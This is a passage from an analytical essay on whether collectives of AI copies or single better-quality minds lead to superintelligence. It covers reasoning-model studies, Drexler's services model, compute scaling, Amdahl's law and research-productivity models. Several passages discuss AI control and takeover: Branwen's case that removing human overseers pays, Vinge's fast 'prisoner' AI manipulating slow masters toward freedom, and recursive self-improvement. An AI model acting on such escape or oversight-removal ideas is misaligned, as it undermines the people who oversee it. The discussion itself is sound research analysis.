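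The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro then counted four conversational behaviors in the written reasoning: asking and answering a question, shifting perspective, setting perspectives in conflict, and reconciling them. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to include a question with an answer, 21 points more likely to include a shift of perspective, and 19 points more likely to include a reconciliation. QwQ-32B showed larger differences, including 29 points for conflicts of perspective, an increase the paper doesn't report for DeepSeek-R1. The comparisons control for the length of the reasoning and the difficulty of the problem.

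Kim and colleagues also had Gemini divide each text among distinct "voices" and describe their personalities and expertise. In the reasoning about one chemistry problem, it found five, including a skeptical checker and a voice that recalled similar reactions. They tested its accuracy on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers, where 1 is perfect. It assigned 82 percent of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 percent when there were four.

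The causal test used a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into thousands of features that people can interpret. They chose a feature that tends to be active on words like "Oh!", at moments of surprise or realization, and strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game of making a target number from given ones. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 puzzles, strengthening the feature raised the model's accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. Strengthening it also made all four conversational behaviors more common and led the model to check its results about six more times per puzzle.

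A doubling of accuracy is a large effect, but it isn't clear that conversation produced it. The researchers also tested features chosen at random. Those associated with conversation raised accuracy only about 4 percentage points more than those that weren't, while the surprise feature raised it by nearly 28 points. Most of the gain therefore seems specific to surprise. A model that keeps interrupting itself will also check more and give up on bad attempts sooner, which helps a single thinker too.

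Training experiments gave better evidence for the value of the conversational form. Kim and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model only for correct Countdown answers and correct formatting. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent over 250 training steps, and it began to question and contradict itself more often. They then added a stage before the reward training, in which some models learned to imitate dialogues between several characters and others a single voice, using the same problems and correct answers. After 40 steps of reward training, the Qwen model trained on dialogues reached 38 percent and the one trained on monologues 28 percent. A Llama model of similar size reached 40 percent after 150 steps with dialogues and about 18 percent with monologues. Dialogue helped these models learn, but the Qwen model that skipped the imitation stage eventually caught up. Dialogue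 may also help simply because it includes more objections and second attempts than a clean derivation does.

The conversational patterns are real, and at least some of them are useful, but the experiments don't establish that there are separate participants. Every text in the judge's accuracy test came from two or more people, so the test doesn't show how many voices the judge would count in one person's notes on a hard problem, which might also include "wait, that can't be right". *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, a study of smaller DeepSeek-R1 models on 300 tasks, describes similar behavior, such as expressing uncertainty and inventing examples to check an idea, without referring to debaters. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the texts are a simulated group's discussion or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Evans and colleagues go further,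 writing that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard problems. For the large models, that claim rests on a statistical analysis of which behaviors accompany correct answers. The direct interventions were on much smaller models, mostly playing an arithmetic game.

If Evans and colleagues are right about the debates, then a group's way of reasoning is valuable, and a single model can reproduce it internally, without protocols, payments or other members. This would support the view that intelligence is social, but weaken the case that superintelligence must be spread across many systems.

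### The objection from integration

Critics of Drexler had already argued that one integrated agent would beat an assembly of parts. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* criticizes "tool AI", a proposal to build systems that only give information and leave all action to people. He first argues that whoever removes the person from such a system gains an economic advantage. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, the program can never run more than twice as fast, however much the rest improves. In chess, teams of people and computers once beat computers alone, but as the programs improved, the human partners began to lose games through their own mistakes.

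Branwen's second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. Unlike a passive tool, an agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question, and which experiment to run next. An agent can also choose not to act, which lets it do anything a tool can, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent can learn when not to act and that its extra abilities require few resources.

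The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed Drexler's services model with him several times, criticized it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, while weak services would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

Ngo argued that many tasks cannot be divided cleanly into separate parts. To write his post, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he drew from conversations, reading and background knowledge and revised as he wrote. He could not see how separate services would share that work. He allowed that a machine could have specialized parts, but thought people would be bad at designing the parts and their connections, because systems that learned their own internal structure were already outperforming those whose structure people had specified.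 He added that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build them once, in one system that can also learn new tasks quickly.

Something would also have to combine the services for each new task, as Agent A did for the financial report but on a larger scale. Ngo thought this overseer would need broad knowledge of the world, superhuman planning and the ability to run for long periods, which would make it much like the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

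Drexler had answers to part of this. His services include agents, as long as their tasks are bounded, so Branwen's case against passive tools largely doesn't apply to his proposal. He also separated the development of a system from its use. Self-driving cars can pool their experience in one development process, and no car needs to be able to redesign itself. The developers' systems can then have the advantages that Branwen sees in choosing data and experiments, while the product stays simple. The overseer's work of coordination can itself be a service. Ngo guessed that Drexler would break it up into bounded services too, and concluded that their real disagreement was over how much performance this would lose. Neither had a measurement of this in 2019. Ngo granted that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI,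 and he thought Drexler's model was a good description of the early steps.

### What general models did to the forecast

OpenAI published GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, a month after Drexler's report. In the following years, one kind of model learned to translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write code, jobs that Drexler had suggested separate systems would do. This fits Ngo's argument about shared faculties. Developers found it cheaper to train general ability once than to build it again for every service. The claim that broad competence would come from assembling narrower parts has held up poorly.

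Other parts of the forecast did better. Companies still sell general models as services and limit their tasks through instructions, extra training and restricted access to tools. Drexler's advice to ask what a system does before asking how it works doesn't require a different model behind each service. Translation turned out as he described, with systems applying broad knowledge of the world to the text. AI has also begun to contribute to its own development without any model rewriting itself. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems already improve their successors by creating and selecting training data.

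Drexler's forecast of demand looks the most doubtful. He saw little reason for anyone to want unified agents that pursue large tasks independently, because a set of services could do the same work. AI companies now train their models to be such agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says they do so because it makes business sense and their users want it, and that training for effectiveness tends to make systems act more like agents whether or not their makers intend it. A company that buys a general agent for a week's work avoids having to divide the task and connect the services.

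General models could still form a decentralized collective, but its members would be much more alike than Drexler's services or the patchwork's specialists. Any division of labor would come mainly from differences in their instructions, tools and experience. Two agents from rival companies could run on the same model and share its blind spots.

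## The view that a better mind beats more minds

A country of copies or a network of agents gets much of its power from adding minds. Some writers think that no number of human-level thinkers, running at any speed, could solve certain problems. If they are right, a collective of human-level AI systems could do an enormous amount of work and still fail to solve problems that a unified superintelligence with a better mind would solve.

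### Vinge's fast dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished thinking faster from thinking better. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a person's that runs much faster. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though he found it hard to say precisely what. He asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living". He allowed that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired it first.

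Vinge thought weak superhumanity could still be dangerous. He asked readers to imagine being held prisoner by masters who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoner. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that within a few of the prisoner's years, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would lead to freedom.

The dog story is about speed, but it applies to numbers too, since a million ordinary dogs wouldn't discover geometry either. The reason they would fail is less clear, because dogs can't reason abstractly and also can't tell one another what they have worked out, so their discoveries don't accumulate. People can do both, and a thousand years of human life has added up to a great deal of insight. The story shows that more of the same mind can be useless when that mind lacks some basic faculty, but it doesn't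 show that human minds lack one.

Vinge thought a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a "Society of Mind", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made of many smaller processes, and that some of its components would be very competent. He therefore did not treat a better mind and a crowd of minds as opposites.

### Chimpanzees and von Neumann

Bostrom bases his case for quality on comparisons between humans and other animals, and between people who have a certain mental ability and people who lack it. A superintelligence might have abilities that we don't notice we lack. One participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group gave an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A mind could have a "codic cortex", a part that models the behavior of computer code as readily as our visual system interprets a scene.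 Programmers know how to prove that code is correct, but the proofs take so much work that it is usually easier to fix the bugs afterwards. A mind with a codic cortex might not write the bugs.

It is hard to tell how much of humanity's success comes from better brains and how much from belonging to a huge collective. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom cited the skills of isolated bands of hunter-gatherers as evidence for the importance of brains, since they take no part in a giant collective. But he conceded in a footnote that the evidence is difficult to interpret. Even an isolated band inherits knowledge that earlier generations passed down through language, so it belongs to a larger group spread over time.

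*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents the question as a debate. One side argues that people landed on the moon and chimpanzees didn't, but there are also many more people than chimpanzees, and people communicate much better. We can't credit individual brains with the share of the moon landing that came from numbers and language. The other side answers that human brains were still necessary, because even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years.

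The other side replies that speech and writing may be gains a species makes only once. If so, a mind better than ours would not pull ahead of us the way we pulled ahead of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky doubted this. He was willing to believe that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but he was extremely skeptical that a species as young as ours had already crossed all of them.

He also thought that improvements in quality needed surprisingly little extra hardware. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a bigger brain had been enough, humans would probably have evolved from our early ancestors much faster. Most of the difference must then be in how the brain works. The mathematician John von Neumann is an example within our own species, because he did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person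 with a brain that was not noticeably larger.

This is good evidence that some minds are better than others and that a better mind can require few extra resources. It is weaker evidence that more minds can't substitute for a better one, and some of Yudkowsky's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. He believed that science gains very little from adding scientists, but he blamed this mostly on human failings such as slow communication, long schooling and bad bureaucracy. He estimated that the brains of 7 billion people perform about 10²⁶ operations a second, enough to run 7 billion von Neumanns who could read one another's thoughts. Such a population would far outdo our civilization, although no member would be more capable than von Neumann was. Yudkowsky's views therefore suggest that a large collective of excellent, well-connected copies could be overwhelmingly powerful even if no single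 copy were strongly superhuman.

### Whether quality is only speed

An argument from the theory of computation would remove the distinction altogether. In the 1930s Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following fixed rules. A universal version of it can carry out any computation that any computer can, and a person with paper and unlimited time can follow the same rules. If thinking is a kind of computation, that person could in principle work through every step of a superintelligence's thinking, and the superintelligence would merely be faster. Bostrom accepts the premise in a note to his book, and one participant in the reading group asked whether his quality superintelligence was then any different from a speed superintelligence.

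The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood, and holds that a machine could surpass them only in speed and memory. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) uses a similar idea. Its human-level minds run on fast computers, but nobody ever becomes superintelligent, because a human-level mind can already think about anything thinkable.

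By Yudkowsky's rough count, a brain has 10¹⁴ connections that each work about 100 times a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ operations a second. A person doing one operation a second on paper could in principle reproduce von Neumann's thought, but each second of it would take about 317 million years. The 7 quadrillion people of Bostrom's MegaEarth, about a million times Earth's population, would need 1.4 seconds if they were perfectly organized, each did one operation a second, and passed on the results without delay.

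Yudkowsky objects that the person doing the simulation would learn nothing. Somebody who can't understand linear algebra could simulate von Neumann on a paper tape and still not understand it, and even an immortal mouse would count as universal in this sense. That is a fair reason not to call the person a genius, but it matters less for a collective. If the tape ends up containing a correct proof, the collective has the proof, whether or not any member can follow it.

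The greater difficulty is finding the right program to run. One participant in the reading group imagined giving a monkey an extremely fast universal computer. The monkey would know that it wanted bananas but not what to compute to get them. The participant thought a person would do better with the same machine but would still often not know which algorithm would solve a real problem. Another participant distinguished an agent that could do any intellectual task if it followed the right procedure from one that can work out the procedure itself.

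Even a very large number of minds can't succeed by trying every program. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text. A billion minds, each testing a billion programs a second, would need about 40,000 years to try them all. With ten more bits, they would need 41 million years. Researchers instead make informed guesses and build on parts that already work. But the ability to guess well is a large part of what people mean by a better mind, and more speed or more searchers will only multiply the guessing ability already there.

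Deutsch's claim covers this creative step too, but no theorem proves the claim in the way that Turing's work proves one machine can run any program. Yudkowsky's evidence against the claim is that many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra and that some probably never could. Nobody has tested whether those people could learn it with a thousand years and a patient teacher, so we can't say whether they lack the ability or only the time. Yudkowsky admitted that the human capacity for abstraction seems sufficient to grasp every future technology we can now imagine. He didn't think this was strong evidence, and we could hardly have imagined a technology we couldn't grasp.

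Human error is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because repeating steps can correct most mistakes. A participant who had once simulated a Turing machine in class thought that even a massive team would find the task hard, and compared it to bookkeeping, which is slow and full of mistakes. But a person who gets 5 percent of steps wrong can do each step three times and take the majority answer. This triples the work but reduces the error rate to about 0.7 percent if the errors are independent.

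More time can make up for some differences in quality, but the amount needed varies. A drug trial with a weak design can be as reliable as a better-designed one if it enrolls more patients. In other cases, the time needed rises sharply. One participant noted that making an algorithm 10 percent faster shortens every job by about the same proportion, while a better algorithm can make a whole class of problems easy. The claim that quality reduces to speed is true but unhelpful if the speed required is a billion times greater than anyone could build.

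### Objections to the three forms

Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, suspected that Bostrom had listed ways of being better alongside a means of becoming better. A baker, for example, can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Collective intelligence seemed to her mainly a way to get things done faster or to do better things. Because a group loses something by dividing its work and communicating, she concluded that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective could, at least as well.

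Grace thought of one counterexample, which is that a group often contains people with different knowledge and approaches, so it can do more productive thinking than one person. She answered that a single fast system could take different approaches at different times. Her answer works if the fast mind can set aside one way of thinking and adopt another, which a collective of identical copies would also need to do.

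For equal amounts of thinking, Grace's conclusion seems right. One mind at a million times human speed could do the work of a million people in turn, without having to coordinate with anyone. But a developer can't take the chips that run a million copies and use them to run one mind at that speed. A language model has to finish each token before it starts the next, and the calculations for each token have to happen in a certain order, so more hardware can speed up one copy only so much. Amodei's range stops at about 100 times human speed. Once one copy can't run any faster, a developer with more chips has to use them to run more copies or a bigger model.

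Other critics object to treating intelligence as a quantity at all. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, wrote that Bostrom assumes intelligence is potentially infinite and has "a well-defined, one-dimensional value". MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) replied that this and several other claims Davis criticized were stronger than anything Bostrom had written. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, quotes a passage in which Bostrom rejects a single scale. He wrote that if we somehow learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, and it might be good at nothing except intelligence tests.

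The same post acknowledges that Bostrom's model of how AI might improve itself treats intelligence as a single number that grows faster with more effort and slower with more resistance. It suggests using a separate number for each ability, each with its own resistance. Growth could still be fast unless an ability that the others depended on stopped improving. Wilks was more critical, calling the model's equation "decorative" and noting its likeness to Ohm's law for electric current.

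Davis also argued that speed only saves time, since a machine that is ten times slower can do all the same things if its users wait ten times as long. The forum post answers with the example of a company that acquires a potion to make its employees ten times faster. The company would probably take over the world unless a rival also got the potion. Davis is right about which tasks a system can eventually finish, but where there are competitors or deadlines, finishing first can decide the outcome. The same reply applies to the universality argument, because even if a better mind only reaches the same thoughts faster, people who take the slower route will lose to faster competitors.

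Wilks raised a different problem, using Bostrom's example of Watson, the IBM question-answering program that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Bostrom thought that a version that knew the whole Library of Congress would be "at least" weakly superintelligent, because it would know far more than any person and think much faster. Wilks objected that Watson combined fairly shallow techniques for finding answers in documents and didn't understand what it searched. He attributed much of its victory to pressing the buzzer faster than people could. On his view, adding speed and knowledge to such a system would not make it intelligent, much as Vinge suggested that speeding up a dog's mind would not give it human insight.

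In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), James Fodor argues that Bostrom shifts among three meanings of "intelligence": the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity, and skill at predicting and planning. Fodor sees a dilemma for the claim that a superintelligence would rapidly improve itself. If intelligence is a mixture of many skills, there is no single quantity that can drive its own growth. If it is one quantity, like IQ, a high score may not make a system good at designing AI. A commenter replied that whether intelligence is a single quantity is irrelevant, because an AI could improve several abilities at once, and that a few underlying abilities might account for most human reasoning.

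Bostrom's claim that any form of superintelligence could in time create the others assumes skill at building AI, so Fodor's objection applies to it. A collective of AI researchers has that skill by definition, but a mind that is brilliant in general might not. The objection doesn't rule out calling one mind better in the extreme case, because a mind that was better than a person at every skill would be better however anyone weighted the skills. In ordinary cases, where each system is better at some things, we can only compare their quality numerically task by task.

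### What extra computation buys

Developers weigh a better model against more use of an existing one whenever they decide how to divide their computing power. They can use more of it for training, which makes a better model, or for running the model they have, which lets it think longer or make more attempts. If extra computation while running a model could always make up for less training at a reasonable price, developers could get the quality of a better model without training one.

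Chess offers a rough example. Yudkowsky wrote that Garry Kasparov examined about two moves a second when he played IBM's Deep Blue, which examined two billion. The usual figure for Deep Blue is about 200 million, but either way it needed at least a hundred million times as much search to compete with his judgment. Better methods later reduced the computation needed. Deep Rybka, a later program, was far stronger than Kasparov on hardware that performed 2.8 billion operations a second.

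In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) measured more precisely how much search can make up for less training. He trained programs to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The programs learned by playing against themselves and searched ahead before each move. A program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. At that rate, a program with a hundredth of the training would need about 225 times the search, a large but not absurd amount. Hex is a favorable case for replacing training with search, because a program can play out the consequences of any move exactly and the rules settle who has won.

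In a 2026 note on measuring AI agents, METR describes a model's ability as a curve that shows its score at each level of spending. If a new model were simply a cheaper version of the old one, its whole curve would shift by a constant factor, and anyone willing to spend, say, ten times as much could get the same results from the old model. METR thinks there is some reason to believe that new models do more than this and reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price.

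Two studies from 2026 that METR quotes support this view. McFadyen and colleagues compared generations of models across a range of budgets and concluded that the gains came mainly from "greater task reach and reliability rather than improved efficiency". Folkerts and colleagues tested agents on simulated multi-step cyberattacks and found that newer models got further with the same number of tokens, and that some kept progressing where others leveled off. These results suggest that a better model can do things that spending more on the old one doesn't achieve, at least within the budgets researchers can afford to test.

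Extra computation helps, but usually by less and less. METR notes that many studies find roughly the same gain in score each time spending increases tenfold. DeepMind introduced AlphaCode, a programming system, in 2022. According to a summary by Kapoor and colleagues, it solved almost no problems in a hard set on its first attempt, over 15 percent with 1,000 attempts and over 30 percent with a million. That is about five percentage points for every tenfold increase in attempts after the first thousand. If all the problems had been equally hard and the attempts independent, a system that solved 15 percent with 1,000 attempts would have solved almost all of them with a million.

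A million copies of a model could make a million attempts at once, so these results also apply to a simple collective whose members work separately on the same problem. Yudkowsky described, without endorsing it, a future in which millions of von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and the curves for repeated attempts look much like that. Copies that work on different problems don't run into this limit, and copies that divide up one problem might do better than copies that each try all of it.

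Many attempts help only if something can pick out the good ones. Brown and colleagues (2024) drew many answers from language models and counted how often at least one was right. This share kept rising as they increased the number of answers ten-thousandfold. But in subjects where no program could check the answers, they had to select one by majority vote or with a model trained to rate answers, and these methods stopped improving after several hundred attempts. If that holds generally, a million copies voting on a question whose answer can't be checked will do little better than a few hundred, while a better model might need only one attempt.

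Erol and colleagues (2025) proposed comparing models on problems with easily checked answers by dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If a weak model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds once in 100 tries, a solution costs $100 on average. With a stronger model that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds half the time, a solution costs $20 on average. The weak model would be cheaper if its price fell to 10 cents per attempt, because a solution would then cost $10. But if it never succeeds on a problem, no discount is enough, and the only way to solve the problem is to use a better model or change how the copies work together.

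Some plateaus are caused more by the test than by the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by METR, reported that without a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the models it tested succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate their time horizons. A low score on a small token budget can therefore understate a model's ability. Bad scaffolding can also cause an early plateau, for example by letting an agent forget what it has already tried.

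Another aspect of quality is the ability to use a bigger budget. According to METR, on most current tasks agents do better than people when there is little to spend, but their scores flatten as spending rises, while people keep improving and eventually overtake them. METR adds that this could change. For now, an agent may be cheaper than a person for a day's work but unable to achieve what a person would with a year's budget. Running more copies increases the budget but doesn't by itself make the copies better at using it.

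## The view that waiting and coordination limit what numbers can do

Adding copies of a model helps only while there is work they can do at the same time. Some researchers expect most large projects to run short of such work quickly, because some steps have to follow others, experiments take time, and workers spend effort keeping one another informed. If they are right, a developer could add a million copies to a project and gain very little, even if each copy were as good as the best human expert.

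The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a broad version of this view. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that the effects of AI depend on how quickly people and organizations change the way they work, and that more computing power does little to speed this up. Genewein and colleagues treat this as one possible future, in which AI's effects are profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and societies have time to adapt.

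Amodei, who predicted the country of geniuses, accepts part of the argument. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he proposed considering the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task gains from extra intelligence when other things it needs, such as experimental data, are scarce. He also acknowledges in his definition of powerful AI that the physical world or slow software may hold the copies back. He and the skeptics therefore disagree mainly about how much of the world's work has to wait for such things.

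The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that, for hard intellectual problems, running more agents in parallel mostly solves the same problems sooner. He says the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers faced this problem when they built machines with many processors. They use a rule from 1967 called Amdahl's law, which Mathews (2026), in *Amdahl's law for AI agents*, applies to programming agents. Suppose one worker needs one unit of time for a job, and a share p of the job divides perfectly among N workers. The divisible part then takes p/N. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The new total is (1 − p) + p/N, and dividing the old time by the new one gives

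speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

As N grows, p/N approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). If 80 percent of a job is divisible, adding workers can make it at most five times as fast. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, by mempko, gives the example of cookies that take ten minutes to shape and ten to bake. Extra bakers shorten only the shaping, so they can at most halve the total time.

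Now take a project that would keep one person busy for 100 days. Eighty are thinking that can be shared out, 15 are thinking in which each step depends on the one before, and five are waiting for something physical, such as a chemical reaction. Faster copies shorten both kinds of thinking, while more copies shorten only the first. The project then takes this many days:

| Copies | At human speed | At 10 times human speed | At 100 times human speed |
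|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 14.5 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 6.5 | 5.2 |

A single copy at ten times human speed finishes before a million copies at human speed. The first hundred human-speed copies save 79 days, and the other 999,900 together save about 19 hours. No combination of speed and number of copies finishes in less than the five days of waiting.

On a project like this, faster copies therefore help more than additional copies that need the same hardware. Hardware that runs 100 copies at human speed could run about ten copies at ten times human speed, and the ten would finish in 7.3 days instead of 20.8. A developer should make each copy as fast as possible before adding more.

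Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people who get more processors usually take on bigger problems. Surfing Complexity's *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* (2026) predicts that programmers will likewise have to do additional work with any time their agents save. If a million copies at human speed spent the full 100 days on a larger project, with 80 of those days on divisible work, they could do 80 million days of divisible thinking, or about 219,000 years. This is useful only if the larger project divides as well as the smaller one did.

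The law also assumes that the divisible part splits evenly. According to *SquidAgent* (2026), which describes a method for deciding when agents should work in parallel, a group takes as long as its slowest worker plus the overhead of parallel work. Suppose three subtasks take 2, 3 and 25 minutes. One agent does them in 30 minutes, and three agents need 25 minutes plus the overhead. If the overhead is more than five minutes, the single agent is faster.

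Genewein and colleagues' bar for superintelligence gives an AI system one year to compete with tens of thousands of experts who have ten. If those experts have already divided up all the work they can, their ten years consist of waiting and steps that depend on one another, which extra copies at human speed would hardly shorten. If the experts spent more than a year waiting for experiments that had to run one after another, even infinitely fast copies following the same plan would fail the test. They would need a plan with fewer experiments. Genewein and colleagues suggest that more capable systems might form better hypotheses and so need fewer experiments, in which case greater capability could reduce the waiting, which extra copies and speed can't do.

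### What coordination costs

Amdahl's law leaves out the effort of dividing the work and fitting the results together. Fred Brooks, who had managed development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs, a hundred form 4,950, and a million form about 500 billion.

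If each member of a million-strong collective spent one second a day on every other member, each day's conversations would take more than 11 days. Human organizations avoid this by having most people talk only to a manager and a few colleagues. If every manager oversees ten people, a million workers need 111,111 managers in six layers. A report from the bottom has to go up through all six layers, which takes time, and details are lost at each step.

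Coordination can make a large group slower than a small one. mempko describes how engineers in the 1990s found that adding processors to a server raised its output up to a point, after which output fell sharply. The 100-day project would behave the same way if every copy added about a minute and a half of coordination to the total. At human speed, the fastest team would have about 280 copies and finish in 20.6 days, while a million copies would need 1,020 days. If each copy added a thousandth as much coordination time, the fastest team would have about 9,000 copies, and a million would finish in 21 days. Cutting coordination time per copy a thousandfold would therefore make the fastest team only about 30 times larger.

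AI systems might achieve savings on that scale. Genewein and colleagues argue that large organizations need deep hierarchies because people communicate slowly, and that an AI chief executive could, fairly literally, talk to every employee. The organization would then need fewer layers, and a central planner could act on much more of what its members know.

Reading still takes time. If each of a million copies sent the chief executive a 100-word message, a person would need about 290 days without sleep to read all 100 million words, and a model that reads 60 times as fast would need almost five days. The executive could have a thousand copies of itself read the messages in about seven minutes, but those copies would then have to combine what they had learned, which brings back some of the hierarchy. Faster communication allows fewer layers and fuller reports, but the organization still needs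 both.

Working out who should do what takes effort of its own, and AI systems seem to be getting better at it. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches managers, says he was wrong to expect that people would need to organize groups of agents as carefully as they build companies, because AI could learn to organize work too. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to send messages and encouraging them to reach goals together. Agents trained this way can choose a structure to suit the task, so people no longer have to design one. Surfing Complexity accepts that AI may eventually automate all the work of coordination, but argues that coordination requires continuous effort. Automation would move that effort from people to the agents, which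 would use tokens to do it.

### Trading tokens for time

A group that finishes sooner usually uses more tokens in total. Genewein and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's essay "Swarm scaling" (2026) among studies of the tradeoff between elapsed time and total tokens as agents are added. How much time the extra tokens save depends on how well the task divides and how the group is organized.

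In the ideal case behind Amdahl's law, adding copies saves time without using more tokens, because the 100-day project needs 95 days of thinking however many copies share it. But each copy has to learn what the project is about. Suppose this takes half a day of reading at human speed. A hundred copies then do 50 extra days of reading, so the project uses about 50 percent more tokens but finishes in about 21 days instead of 100, which is a good trade. A million copies would do 500,000 days of reading, more than 5,000 times the thinking the project needs, and would finish less than a day sooner than the hundred.

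*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) measured a similar tradeoff on competitive programming problems. A single attempt used about 60,000 tokens and was right about 34 percent of the time. The model then used up to 7.6 million tokens on further work. At every budget, repeatedly revising one answer gave better results than making separate attempts in parallel, though the parallel attempts finished sooner. Combining the two worked best, because separate attempts explored different solutions after revision had stopped helping. A developer short of chips should therefore prefer long chains of thought, while one short of time may have to use parallel ones.

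*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula for how well a group of AI research agents performs, given the number of agents and the hours they have. The formula predicts diminishing returns to both, and less benefit from extra agents when the group already has plenty of time. However, these properties were built into the formula before it was fitted. It also assumes that the group's score approaches perfect as the number of agents grows, however little time there is, which Amdahl's law rules out for any task with serial steps. The formula was fitted to groups of one to eight agents over 72 hours, so it is of little use for predicting what a million would do.

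Naam compares the gains measured with up to about 100 agents to the gains researchers assume when they predict that AI will rapidly improve itself. He finds that the measured gains are far smaller, and the gap grows to many orders of magnitude when he extends both curves to a billion agents. This is a fair challenge to those predictions, but no one has tested anywhere near a billion agents, and Naam says he would like more data. The curve also depends on how the agents work together. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), independent agents reached most of their eventual gain by 20 agents, while cooperating teams kept improving beyond that number.

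### Why research gets harder

Research is the work on which the debate matters most, because a collective that can do AI research could design better minds. Economists describe it with a production function, a formula that relates what goes into an activity to what comes out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, begin with the economist Charles Jones's model of 1995 and apply it to AI. They write A for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability, and L for research labor. With constant exponents, the model is

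improvement in A per year = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much researchers duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls it the "stepping-on-toes parameter". If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. In that case, a large collective would lose most of its labor to duplication but still greatly outpace a human field.

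The exponent β measures how much harder new improvements become as old ones accumulate. Dividing the formula by A gives the rate of growth, L^λ / A^β. If β is above zero, growth slows when the number of researchers is fixed, so a field has to keep adding researchers to grow at the same rate. A single increase in the number of researchers, however large, raises the growth rate only for a while.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that it takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to sustain Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips. Cunningham and colleagues report similar declines in research productivity in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

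Genewein and colleagues reply that an 18-fold increase in researchers is small when the researchers are programs. A company could run 20 times as many copies within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year and conclude that a little over one year of growth would supply the whole increase at the same cost.

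They admit that "at the same cost" is slightly generous, because part of the tenfold growth comes from companies spending more. The conclusion still holds, because they estimate that the cost of a fixed piece of work falls at least fourfold a year, which would let a constant budget buy 18 times as many copies in about two years. But in chips, the 18-fold increase sustained decades of progress. A collective that made the same progress in a year or two would reach the harder problems decades sooner, and would need another large increase to keep going.

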